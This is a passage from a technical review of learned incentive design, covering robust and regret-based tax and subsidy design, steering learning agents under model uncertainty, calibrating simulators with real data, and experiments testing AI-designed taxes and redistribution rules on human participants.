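The robust designer's result is within its margin of error of the best result for every type of agent, although it trained with only the original agents' payoffs. It does better with the original agents than the ordinary designer trained on them (221 against 104). A robust designer should normally do somewhat worse with those agents, so the ordinary designer had probably settled on a poor policy or prepared for the wrong equilibrium. The results are noisy (the margin of error on the 221 is 81), and Zhao and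 colleagues kept only the best 10 of 20 runs of each method, chosen in a separate validation environment.

The second experiment uses Gather-Trade-Build with four taxpayers, and the designer maximises equality times productivity. The parameter η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to a taxpayer, and it is 0.23 in training. The test taxpayers have other values of η or a larger entropy bonus, which makes their behaviour more random.

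| Tax | As in training | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | More random | Much more random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust, ε = −30 | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

Zhao and colleagues report a welfare gain of up to 15%, "even when facing previously unseen boundedly rational RL taxpayers". The figure matches the first column, where the robust tax scores 375 and an economy without taxes scores 326, but the taxpayers in that column have the same preferences and randomness as in training. For the other taxpayers, the gain over no taxes ranges from 1% to 23%. Compared with the Saez tax, a more demanding baseline, the robust tax ranges from 13% worse to 8% better.

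The paper also claims that the robust tax is within standard error of the best tax for every type of taxpayer, but in all columns except the first, the gap is larger than the two margins of error combined. This is partly because the full comparison includes AI Economist taxes trained on exactly the taxpayers in the test, which a robust tax would not be expected to match. At η = 0.27, however, the best tax is the Saez tax, which had no such advantage.

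The robust tax beats the original AI Economist by more than the margins of error for two types of taxpayer. The gain is only 3% at η = 0.11 but 33% at η = 0.27, where it scores 164 against 123. Even the larger gain may not come from robustness. When Zhao and colleagues trained the AI Economist on taxpayers with η = 0.27, it scored 137 on them, less than the score with no taxes. The taxpayers had the same preferences in training and testing, so a wrong prediction of those preferences cannot explain the low score.

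The allowance of −30 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Taken literally, it requires every taxpayer to lose at least 30 by deviating, which allows for no irrationality. The algorithm estimates the gains from a limited sample of deviations, so the estimates can be negative and the setting may still have permitted some harmful behaviour. But the number isn't derived from any stated bound on the taxpayers' errors. The matrix games are therefore better evidence for the method than the tax results.

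### Training over many parameter values

Roboticists developed a simpler approach called domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws its parameters at random for each run and the policy trains across all the draws. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the objective as the expected reward over the distribution of parameters, so domain randomisation is an average-case method. An incentive designer would choose x to maximise average welfare across the draws, with agents responding to each one. The agents should know their own costs and tastes in each run, but the designer should not, because it won't know them in reality either.

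Zhao and colleagues trained the AI Economist on each value of η separately but not on a mixture of values. A comparison with a version trained on a mixture would show whether searching for the worst equilibrium adds anything beyond varying the taxpayers' preferences.

The modeller has to choose the range of parameters. Earlier work tuned it by hand, with no clear rule for the best choice, according to *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019). In robotics, *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) found that sampling the range uniformly can also produce poor and erratic policies. It instead trains more often on the draws where the policy behaves most differently from how it behaves in a reference simulator. An adversary can also choose the draws, but *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021),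 a review, warns that the results are sensitive to how much power the adversary has. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied randomisation to AI agents that use software tools, adding noisy text, temporary failures and irrelevant tools instead of changing friction or mass.

Randomisation can also lose its effect during a run. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the simulator draws a parameter once and keeps it fixed, a policy that observes the results gradually infers its value. The policy then specialises in that value and reacts slowly if it changes. For example, an average of 100 old observations moves only halfway to a new level after 100 new ones. Mueller and colleagues let the hidden parameter drift during each run, so its value stays uncertain. In financial hedging problems, policies trained this way stayed robust for longer and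 performed better on real market data.

A designer that adjusts taxes every year has the same reason to stay uncertain, since taxpayers can discover new loopholes long after it has learned from the simulator how they respond. However, the results from Mueller and colleagues may not carry over directly, because they study markets that the policy cannot influence, whereas a tax changes the behaviour the designer learns from.

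### Errors in how the world changes

Robust Markov games address a different error, which is in the simulator's probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Each agent maximises its worst-case reward over all transition probabilities within a set distance of the simulator's. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 90% and to a state worth 0 otherwise. An agent that allows for an error of 10 percentage points values the action at 8 instead of 9.

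*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) changes how an agent combines this caution with uncertainty about the other agents. Suppose another agent chooses left or right with equal probability, and left leads to the state worth 10 and right to the one worth 0. Earlier models moved 10 percentage points of probability to the bad state for each choice separately. Left is then worth 9 and right still 0, for an average of 4.5. Shi and colleagues average over the other agent's choices first and then move the 10 points, which gives 4. They argue from experiments in behavioural economics that people handle uncertainty about others this way.

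Their version also needs less data when there are many agents. Earlier bounds on the number of samples grew with the product of the agents' numbers of actions, which is about 9.8 million for ten agents with five actions each. The new bound grows with the sum, which is 50, but has an extra factor of H³/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is now the accuracy of the solution. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 100,000, so the new bound is about half the old one for ten agents and about one ten-millionth of it for twenty. Shi and colleagues caution that the bounds apply to different kinds of game, so the comparison is only a rough guide. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends the approach to games with too many states to list.

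These games have no designer, and each agent protects only itself. The games matter for incentive design because cautious agents respond differently to payments. In the earlier contract example, careful work cost the agent 72 and succeeded 90% of the time, careless work succeeded 10% of the time, and a payment of 90 per success was just enough to induce careful work. An agent that allows for success rates 20 percentage points lower counts on success 70% of the time with careful work and never with careless work. It needs 72/0.7, or about 103, per success to work carefully, so it will work carelessly if the designer offers 90.

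*Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) has the designer guard against uncertain transitions. The designer faces many agents and an unknown disturbance to its own state, and it limits its cost to a fixed multiple of the disturbance's size. The motivating examples are taxes, ride-hailing subsidies and carbon prices. The method requires linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and the designer must know the agents' costs exactly.

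| Approach | Error covered | Objective | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Behaviour and equilibrium selection | Designer's worst case | The rules of the game are right |
| Domain randomisation | Parameters | Designer's average | The true values lie in the chosen range |
| Shi and colleagues | Transitions | Each agent's worst case | Rewards are right |
| Xiang and Shi | Transitions | Designer's worst case | Agents' costs are right |
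| Li and colleagues | Equilibrium selection | Designer's worst case | Agents' payoffs are right |

### What caution costs

Worst-case design can give up a lot in the likely case. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the designer, and the agent's cost is 4 with probability 95% and 8 otherwise. Paying 8 guarantees a profit of 2. Paying 4 earns 5.7 on average but nothing if the cost is 8. A designer who maximizes worst-case profit would pay 8, even if the chance of the high cost were one in a million, because the worst case doesn't depend on probabilities.

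Designing for the worst case can also give too much weight to situations that are bad whatever the designer does. In the resource-fee example, suppose the harm from each unit of use is either 3 or 5. Welfare is always lower when the harm is 5, so a worst-case designer considers only that possibility and charges 5.

| Fee | Welfare if harm is 3 | Welfare if harm is 5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
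| 4 | 24 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

The last column shows the designer's regret, which is how much more welfare it could have had if it had known the harm. A designer that minimises its largest regret charges 4, as does one that maximises average welfare with equal probabilities. In the payment problem, paying 4 has a regret of at most 2 and paying 8 has one of up to 4, so minimising the largest regret again selects the less cautious option. In Samuelson's game, it selects the safe choice B, whose regret is at most 1, over T, whose regret can reach 49. Minimising the largest regret therefore keeps the protection when that sacrifices little welfare. But to calculate regret, the designer has to run a separate search for the best incentive in each scenario. Maximising an average requires only one search, but the designer has to supply probabilities that it may not have.

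A designer can also combine the two concerns. *Sim2Act* (2026) trains policies to achieve a high expected return in the simulator while limiting how much performance falls when the simulator's predictions change. The designer must then decide how much expected return to give up for robustness. Better information about the agents also reduces the need for caution. Li and colleagues note that a designer who can predict which equilibrium the agents will choose should plan for that one. Data from real agents can also narrow the set of plausible responses.

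Protecting against the worst plausible response sometimes requires little sacrifice. The robust tax scored only 3% below the AI Economist on taxpayers like those in training. In the game between two firms, a designer that wants both to choose standard A can offer 11 to any firm that chooses A while the other chooses B, the kind of promise Ivanov and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both firms then choose A, so the designer never has to pay.

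The harder objection is that a robust incentive protects only against errors within the set of possibilities the designer considered. Suppose the water authority considers every harm from 3 to 5 but leaves out private wells, which cost 3 a unit to pump. It charges 5 if it plans for the worst case and 4 if it minimises regret. Either fee makes all the agents switch to their wells, and welfare falls to −3.5 if the true harm is 4. Considering a wider range of harms would not help, because the authority would still be leaving out the wells.

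If someone thinks of wells in advance, the authority could instead include a second simulator that has them. At the true harm of 4, a fee of 3 gives a welfare of 17.5 with or without wells, provided that agents don't drill when it saves them nothing. A fee of 4 gives 18 without wells and −3.5 with them. Choosing a fee of 3 over a fee of 4 would therefore lower welfare by 0.5 if there are no wells and raise it by 21 if there are.

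## Correcting the model with data from real agents

After deploying an incentive, the designer can use real agents' responses to correct its model and then the incentive. For example, a water authority that leaves private wells out of its simulator will learn about them soon after it starts charging for water. Such corrections can fix errors that nobody anticipated, which robust design cannot do, but real agents suffer from the early mistakes.

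### Steering agents whose learning rule is unknown

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer that pays agents while they are still learning, without knowing how they learn. One example is the Stag Hunt, in which two agents each choose to hunt or gather. Each gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Both hunting and both gathering are equilibria, but gathering is safer. If the other agent hunts with probability p, hunting brings 5p on average and gathering brings 2 + 2p, so hunting is better only when p is above 2/3. If both agents start with a probability of hunting below 2/3, they will learn to gather.

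The designer can prevent this by paying for hunting. At p = 1/2, hunting brings 0.5 less than gathering, so any bonus above 0.5 makes the agents hunt more often. Once p passes 2/3, they keep doing so without a bonus. The designer wants a small steering gap, which is how far the agents end up short of the desired behaviour, and a low steering cost, which is the total amount paid.

The size and duration of the bonus depend on how the agents learn. Huang and colleagues assume that an agent's next policy depends only on its current policy and current rewards. They call such agents Markovian and cite evidence that people rely too heavily on recent experience. The designer has a finite set of candidate learning rules, one of which is correct, and a simulator for each. The designer can practise on the simulators as often as it likes, but it gets only one run with the real agents and cannot reset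 them.

The designer trains an incentive policy to maximise, on average over the candidates,

β × (value of the agents' final behaviour) − (total payments),

where β is the weight on the outcome. Each payment may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the policy can start with a moderate bonus and raise it if the agents react slowly. The designer doesn't retrain the policy after deployment, because the policy already specifies what to do after every possible history.

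Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough β brings the agents close to the target under every candidate rule, provided that some policy can steer them even more precisely. Their formula for β is very cautious. For two agents, 500 steps, payments of at most 1 and a gap of 0.01, it requires a β of 100,000 even with a single candidate. In their Stag Hunt experiments, they found by trial that a β of 20 or 70 was enough.

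### Payments as experiments

The designer also learns from how the agents respond to each payment, but may learn nothing from the cheapest one. In the Stag Hunt at p = 1/2, a bonus of exactly 0.5 makes both agents indifferent, so fast and slow learners both stay where they are and the designer cannot tell them apart. A bonus of 1 moves both kinds, and the fast learners move further.

When there are few candidates, the designer can keep a running probability for each. Suppose the agents' learning rate varies around either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the designer considers the two averages equally likely. After observing a rate of 1.0 once, the designer should put the probability that the average is 1.0 at 62%. After nine observations that average 1.0, that probability should rise to 99%. These probabilities and the agents' current behaviour contain everything useful in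 the history, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use them to find a good policy.

This becomes impractical with many candidates. If each of ten agents can be one of three types, there are 59,049 combinations. For such cases, Huang and colleagues divide the interaction into two phases. The designer first uses payments chosen to maximise its chance of identifying the correct candidate. It then selects the candidate that best explains the agents' reactions and steers them as if that candidate were certain to be correct.

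The first phase can be short if, whatever the agents are currently doing, some payment makes each candidate react measurably differently from the others. The required number of steps then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a 5% chance of error, going from 2 candidates to 59,049 makes the bound on the number of steps less than four times as large.

### Results with simulated agents

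Huang and colleagues tested the running-probability method on the Stag Hunt with the two learning rates above. The "real" agents were also simulated. They counted a run as successful if its final outcome was within 0.01 of the best possible.

| Incentive policy | Success, slow learners | Payments, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Payments, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
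| Trained for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks both possibilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Assuming that agents learn fast is clearly dangerous, while the policy trained for slow learners almost always succeeds with either kind. If both kinds are equally likely, it succeeds in 99.5% of runs and pays 9.4 on average, compared with 93% and 8.3 for the policy that tracks both. Learning about the agents therefore saved money here but made success less likely than planning for slow learners. The tracking policy's 13% failure rate with slow learners probably comes from imperfect training, since 500 steps give a designer ample time to identify the learning rate.

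In a harder test of the two-phase method, the designer benefits only when ten agents all choose action A. If each does so 90% of the time, the designer gets only 35% of the maximum. Some agents are "avaricious", meaning that they learn more slowly when the payments they expect exceed a threshold, so the designer has to pay them for longer. Below the threshold, they behave exactly like normal agents, so small test payments cannot identify them.

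The trained exploration identified nearly all the agents' types within 30 steps, whereas random payments needed more than 300. In three test populations, the designer then did about as well as one that had known the types from the start. These results support choosing test payments deliberately, but the true types were always among the candidates. If a real agent follows a rule outside that set, the designer will still select a candidate and steer the agent as if that candidate were correct.

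In these tests, the designer also observed the agents' policies or learning rates, which it could not do with people. But in Huang and colleagues' grid-world version of the Stag Hunt, the designer saw only the agents' recent movements. It still steered them to hunt together, though in that test it did not have to identify an unknown learning rule.

### Large populations and payments that never stop

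*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) extends steering to very large populations. It uses mean-field games (MFGs), in which interchangeable agents affect one another only through the overall distribution of behaviour. The designer doesn't know the agents' original rewards or how actions change an agent's state. In each round, the designer observes the distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent, including noisy measurements of that agent's rewards.

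Widmer and colleagues assume that the agents have no adaptive regret, which means that over any stretch of rounds, the extra reward an agent could have earned by keeping to one fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many learning rules satisfy this assumption, whereas Huang and colleagues need a list of candidate rules.

Suppose first that the agents care only about the designer's payments, and that the designer wants them split evenly between two locations. The designer can pay more at the less crowded one. If the split is 70/30, one of Widmer and colleagues' payment rules gives each agent 0 at the crowded location and 0.4 at the other, an average of 0.12 per agent. At 55/45, the payments are 0 and 0.1, and the average is 0.045. At an even split, both payments are zero.

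When the designer doesn't know which distributions are possible, it considers every model consistent with the data and aims for the best outcome that any of them allows. It either achieves that outcome or collects data that rule out the mistaken model. The designer changes its target only when some count of observations has doubled, which gives the agents time to adapt.

For standard learning rules, the cumulative steering gap and payments grow in proportion to T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The averages per round therefore shrink towards zero in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving the guaranteed average gap takes 16 times as many rounds. A platform that adjusts payments every minute might be able to run that many rounds, but a government that changes taxes once a year could not.

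The designer has to keep paying if the agents would otherwise prefer to do something else. Suppose driving is worth 3 to each commuter and taking the bus is worth 1. A city that wants everyone on the bus has to pay each commuter at least 2 per trip, and if it stops, people will go back to driving. In the Stag Hunt, the designer can stop paying once the agents hunt together, because hunting together is already an equilibrium.

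Widmer and colleagues therefore compare the payments with a baseline that raises the reward for every action to a common maximum. If the maximum is 5, the baseline pays 4 for the bus and 2 for driving, which leaves commuters indifferent. The excess per round over this baseline shrinks towards zero, but the baseline costs 4 per bus trip when 2 would be enough. It would also pay commuters who already preferred the bus. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist, and finding one would matter more in practice than making the excess shrink faster.

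### Adjusting the simulator by real results

The designer could also use real data to correct the simulator in which it searches for incentives. Anand and colleagues tune a simulator to improve the real performance of the policy trained in it, rather than the simulator's predictive accuracy. They calculate how a small change in each simulator parameter would alter the trained policy and therefore the real reward, using the same implicit differentiation as the hypergradient. The policy need not finish training before each adjustment, as long as it learns faster than the simulator changes. If several simulators lead to equally good policies, the modeller can choose the one that fits the data best.

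Their most realistic test is a simulated quadcopter that has to hover at a set point. The training simulator started with half the correct mass, and the policy trained in it made the quadcopter hover in the wrong place. Adjusting the simulator based on performance in the "real" system nearly removed the error, although the mass settled at the wrong value. Training the policy further on the "real" system also reduced the error, so the test doesn't show that correcting the simulator is better than correcting the policy directly.

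The method also uses a lot of data. In a test with only three states, each adjustment used 1,000 steps in the "real" environment, and the learning curve covers about 6,000 adjustments, or about 6 million steps. Every "real" environment in the paper was another simulation, and none contained agents with interests of their own.

The method can also fail when an agent's response to an incentive changes abruptly at a threshold. In the earlier payment example, the agent refused an offer of 4 because its true cost was 4.2. Raising the simulated cost from 4 to 4.1 leaves the profit at zero, so the designer can't tell from real performance which way to adjust the estimate. If the simulated cost starts at 5, the agent accepts, and lowering the estimate raises the profit until the offer falls below 4.2 and the agent refuses.

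### Errors that change the ranking

*Sim2Act* needs only past records. Its calibration method is based on the observation that a simulator can be accurate on average and still rank actions wrongly. Suppose three subsidies would produce welfare of 10, 9 and 2, and a simulator predicts 9, 9.5 and 5. The largest error is in the third prediction, but it is harmless because that subsidy still ranks last. The smaller errors in the first two make the designer choose the second subsidy instead of the first.

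During calibration, an adversary puts more weight on the actions with the largest errors, and the simulator then learns to reduce those errors. This does not quite match the stated aim, because the weights depend on the size of an error and not on whether it changes the ranking. In the example, the adversary would concentrate on the third subsidy. Putting the most weight on actions whose predicted values are near the top would match the aim more closely.

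The tests used three sets of supply-chain records and scored decisions on profit and on-time delivery. On the largest dataset, the new simulator was about as accurate overall as its predecessor, Sim2Dec (93.52% against 93.51%), but the full method's decisions scored 1.8% higher. The gains on the other two datasets were 1.4% and 3.4%. When the experimenters added noise on the largest dataset, the average score in the worst 5% of cases was 0.61, against 0.53 for Sim2Dec. Calibration alone reduced the profit lost under noise from 6.9% to 4.8%.

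These results support the general idea of calibrating for decisions, but they are weak evidence that calibration corrected the errors that matter. The paper argues that simulators are least accurate for rare actions, yet its main examples of improvement involve the most common actions. The records also don't show what would have happened under different shipping decisions, so the scores for new decisions rely on predictions. Nor do the results test calibration on strategic agents, because the data contain no customers or suppliers who change their behaviour in response to the policy.

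### Simulator, designer and agents

Using real performance to correct a simulator for incentive design creates a problem with three levels. Write θ for the simulator's parameters and x̂(θ) for the incentive that scores best in that simulator, where simulated agents give their best response. The top-level problem is to

choose θ to maximise W(x̂(θ), a*(x̂(θ))),

where W is real welfare and a* is the real agents' response. To evaluate one value of θ, the designer has to solve the whole two-level problem in the simulator and then try the resulting incentive on real agents.

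Zheng and colleagues solved a small version of this problem when they searched for the elasticity that gave the best Saez tax. The simple tax formula served as the simulator and Gather-Trade-Build as reality. Unlike a government, they could retrain a population for every trial.

By the chain rule, the effect of θ on real welfare is

dW/dθ = (dW/dx) · (dx̂/dθ).

The first factor is the hypergradient for the real agents. The second is the rate at which the chosen incentive changes with the simulator's parameters. In the resource-fee example, the designer charges a fee equal to its estimate of the harm, so the second factor is 1 for that estimate. If the estimate is 5 and the true harm is 4, the first factor is −1, so the designer should lower the estimate. The second factor is zero for the estimated benefit of water, which doesn't affect the fee, so more trials won't correct any error in that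 estimate.

A designer that can measure dW/dx on real agents could also adjust the fee directly, without correcting the simulator. Correcting the simulator is worthwhile when a few uncertain parameters determine a complicated incentive. If one elasticity determines seven tax rates, the designer has to find only one number through real trials instead of seven. But if the simulator lacks a mechanism such as trade, there may be no value of the elasticity that gives a good tax schedule.

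### When a correct model raises the designer's costs

Correcting the model of the agents may make the designer worse off. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) studies a leader and a follower that jointly control a moving system. Partway through, the leader updates its belief about the follower's best response and plans again. In one example, the leader's total cost is 347.2 with the correct belief throughout and 299.4 with a particular wrong one. The wrong belief exaggerates the follower's willingness to act, so the leader does almost nothing. The follower sees this plan and does more of the work.

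The mistake helps because it has the same effect as a commitment. In the two-stage contract from Ivanov and colleagues, the designer earned more if it could commit to paying nothing after a failure. A designer will plan to pay nothing anyway if it wrongly believes that careful work after a failure would cost more than it is worth. If the agent knows this, the designer gets the same benefit without committing.

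This is a reason to judge a correction by its results as well as its accuracy, but not to prefer wrong models. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran sets of 1,000 simulations of a collision-avoidance game. Wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost, but they usually gave a much higher one, and the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost on average. A leader that updated its beliefs from observations also did nearly as well as possible on average. A designer would need to know the correct model to choose a wrong model that helps, and if it could also commit to a plan, it could adopt the better plan openly.

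### Few trials and misleading data

Real performance is often a noisy measure of how well an incentive works. In the resource-fee example, charging 5 instead of 4 lowers welfare by only 0.5. Suppose rainfall makes welfare vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 2. The authority would have to observe each fee for 128 years for the difference in welfare to be twice its standard error. This mistake does little harm, but the same noise would also hide errors in incentives where mistakes do more. Measuring the harm directly, for example from the fall in the water table, would probably be much quicker.

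Data collected while agents are still adapting can also make the model worse. Suppose the authority wants use to fall from 10 units to 6 and introduces a fee of 4, which would eventually achieve this. Users move only halfway to their best response in the first year, so use falls to 8. If the authority recalibrates its model with that year's data, it will conclude that each unit of fee lowers use by only half a unit, and will double the fee to 8. Use will eventually fall to 2, and welfare will fall to 10, the same level of welfare as with no fee.

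A longer wait would prevent this mistake but leave time for even fewer trials. The authority could also model the speed of adjustment, as Huang and colleagues do, and estimate it from how use changes over several months.

### Agents that mislead the designer

Agents that know the designer is learning may behave badly at first to get better terms later. Suppose a task is worth 10 to the designer and costs the agent either 4 or 6, with equal probability. The designer offers 4.5 in the first of ten rounds and keeps the offer there if the agent accepts. If the agent refuses, the designer concludes that the cost is 6 and pays 6 from then on.

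An agent with a cost of 4 gains 0.5 a round by accepting, or 5 over ten rounds. If it refuses once, it gains 2 in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 18 in total.

| Designer's approach | Average profit over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Learns from the first response, agents honest | 45.5 |
| Pays 6 from the start | 40 |
| Learns from the first response, low-cost agents bluff | 36 |

Learning raises the designer's payoff by 5.5 if the agents are honest, but lowers it by 4 if they bluff. Adding bluffers to the set of candidate models doesn't solve the problem, because a low-cost agent that bluffs and a high-cost agent both refuse an offer of 4.5 and accept an offer of 6. Assuming that agents have no regret doesn't rule out bluffing either. The bluffer would have gained only 0.5 more by always accepting the offers the designer actually made, but this calculation ignores that the later offers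 were high because of the bluffer's refusal.

The avaricious agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment come close to this behaviour, but they follow a fixed rule and do not plan. A planning agent could behave normally for the 30 exploration steps, then slow down once the designer had stopped updating its estimate of the agent.

One defence is to base each agent's terms on how other agents respond, so that an agent cannot raise its own pay by refusing. This suits large populations, where the designer can learn about costs from thousands of independent workers. It is less useful if one company owns most of the agents, since the company can have some of them refuse so that the others are paid more.

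## Whether learned incentives work on people and language-model agents

Nearly all studies so far have tested their incentives on simulated agents, even when those agents represented "real" ones. A few researchers have paid people to respond to a learned incentive. Their experiments are short online games with small stakes, but they give the most direct evidence on transfer.

### A learned tax on Mechanical Turk

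In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested a tax from the AI Economist on people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four gathered materials and built houses on the same map as the simulated agents. They played five-minute episodes under four systems in random order: no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Sessions lasted about half an hour, and participants earned $11.26 on average, including a bonus that rose with their utility in the game.

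Zheng and colleagues had to change the game for human players. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Moving and gathering no longer required labour, and building required 50% more to compensate. The screen also showed players how many more houses would be profitable that year. People earned less than trained agents, so Zheng and colleagues divided the tax brackets' income thresholds by three. Otherwise, few players would have reached the upper brackets.

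The learned tax was also simpler than in the simulation, where its rates could change every year. Zheng and colleagues gave people one fixed schedule, called "Camelback" after its shape. Its rates were higher than those of the other taxes on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, before the rescaling.

| Measure | Episodes analysed | Result for the learned tax |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 51 | Similar to the Saez tax, significantly better than no tax |
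| Income-weighted welfare | 60 | Significantly better than all three alternatives |

The two results come from separate batches of episodes, with just over 50 participants in each analysis. In simulation, the learned tax beat the Saez tax by 16% on equality times productivity, but it had no such lead with people. The fixed schedule used with people may not have had that lead in simulation either, since Zheng and colleagues describe it as only "competitive" with the Saez tax there.

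The removal of trade is another possible reason. In the simulation, the most skilled agent bought more materials from poorer agents under the learned tax than under the Saez tax, which raised the poorer agents' incomes. This couldn't happen in a game without trade. Zheng and colleagues changed the game and the players at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Training simulated agents in the modified game and comparing them with the human players would separate them.

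The learned tax raised income-weighted welfare, but this is limited evidence about incentives. The measure gives more weight to players with fewer coins, so a tax that transfers more money to them can raise it even if nobody changes how much they work. The equality-productivity result is more informative because it suggests that people did not reduce their work enough to cancel out the tax's redistribution.

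Some choices in the analysis also make the results less certain. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of 125 episodes because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or inactive players. But a tax that discouraged work would also lower production, so this rule would remove its worst results. In the first batch, they compared taxes participant by participant, although all four players in an episode share the same equality and productivity values. The test therefore counts one outcome up to four times, which makes differences look more reliable than they are. They avoided this problem in the second batch by comparing whole groups.

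Some people also blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents did not do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading, since players who can't buy from a neighbour have less reason to leave that neighbour alone. However, a tax year lasted only 30 seconds, so players had little time to discover the trick of alternating between high and low incomes. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well the tax resists gaming.

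### A redistribution rule that people vote for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained their designer on imitations of people instead of agents that maximise an assumed utility. In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the designer chooses how to divide it. One "head" player receives 10 coins, and the three "tail" players all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins.

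Each coin contributed to the fund becomes 1.6 coins. If the designer divides the fund equally among four players, the contributor gets back only 0.4 of a coin. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, although four players with 10 coins each would end up with 16 each if they all contributed everything. The designer can change this incentive by making payouts depend on contributions.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game, then trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. They then tested the rule on new people, added the results to the networks' training data and repeated the process.

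In the tests, each person played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for one of them. A rule's share of the votes determined the probability that the group would play a final paid block under it, so nobody gained by voting strategically.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
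| Libertarian | 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | According to the fraction of their coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | As the referee decides | 63.3% |
| Learned with rational players | Mostly to tail players when they have fewer coins | 57.2% |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half their coins. A tail player who contributes 2 of 2 coins therefore does well, while a head player who contributes 4 of 10 gets very little back. The learned rule was generally popular, but when tail players had only 2 coins, it won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

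The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They rewarded tail players less for generous contributions than the learned rule did. Koster and colleagues compared the referees with the learned rule at only one distribution of coins, so the result doesn't show that the rule would beat experienced policymakers, or even these referees in other conditions.

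### Imitated players and rational players

The last row of the table most directly compares virtual players fitted to human behaviour with players assumed to be rational. Koster and colleagues trained a second designer in the same way, except that its virtual players maximised their own returns. They then had 736 new participants try both rules. The rule trained on rational players paid mostly the tail players, who outnumber the head player and could outvote it. Head players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the tail players were worse off too.

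Imitations of human players can capture responses that self-interest alone does not explain. Under the libertarian rule, each contributed coin returns 1.6 to the contributor whatever the others do, so a selfish player should contribute everything. But in an earlier experiment, head players contributed less under this rule when the others had fewer coins. A simulation with perfectly selfish players would therefore overestimate the size of the fund.

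But people's departures from self-interest can't fully explain the second designer's failure. A selfish head player would also stop contributing if it got almost nothing back, so a good simulation of rational players should have predicted the collapse. The failure may partly come from how the simulated rational players learned. The two learned rules did equally well when all players had the same number of coins, so fitted behaviour helped in this game when players started out unequal. The experiment does not establish that it always transfers better.

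Imitation also requires a lot of data. The researchers trained the virtual players on records of about 4,000 people. The Lucas critique applies to these records as well, because they describe behaviour under particular rules, and a network trained on them may wrongly predict how people behave under an unusual rule. Repeating the process with data from each new rule reduces this risk, because the virtual players then learn from how people behave under the rules the designer chooses.

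### Managing a shared resource

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a harder problem, in which decisions affect later rounds. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, the designer allocates part of the pool to each player, who keeps some of it and returns the rest. Returned units grow in number before they go back into the pool. The designer's objective is to maximise the total that players keep over the whole game, which requires keeping the pool from running out.

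Two simple allocation rules fail. If everyone gets an equal share, players can keep everything and rely on others to replenish the pool, so the pool usually collapses. If allocations are proportional to what players returned last time, a player who receives little can return only a little, and so receives even less next round. Players drop out one by one until a single player is left to maintain the pool.

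The researchers tested the learned rule and three baselines on 640 people, with 40 groups of four for each rule. The third baseline mixed equal and proportional allocation.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | About 36% |

Players kept about two and a half times as much under the learned rule as under the proportional rule, the best baseline. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The learned rule was more generous when the pool was full, and it cut off players who returned too little but soon let them back in. Brief exclusion punishes free riding without the permanent exclusion that ruined the proportional rule.

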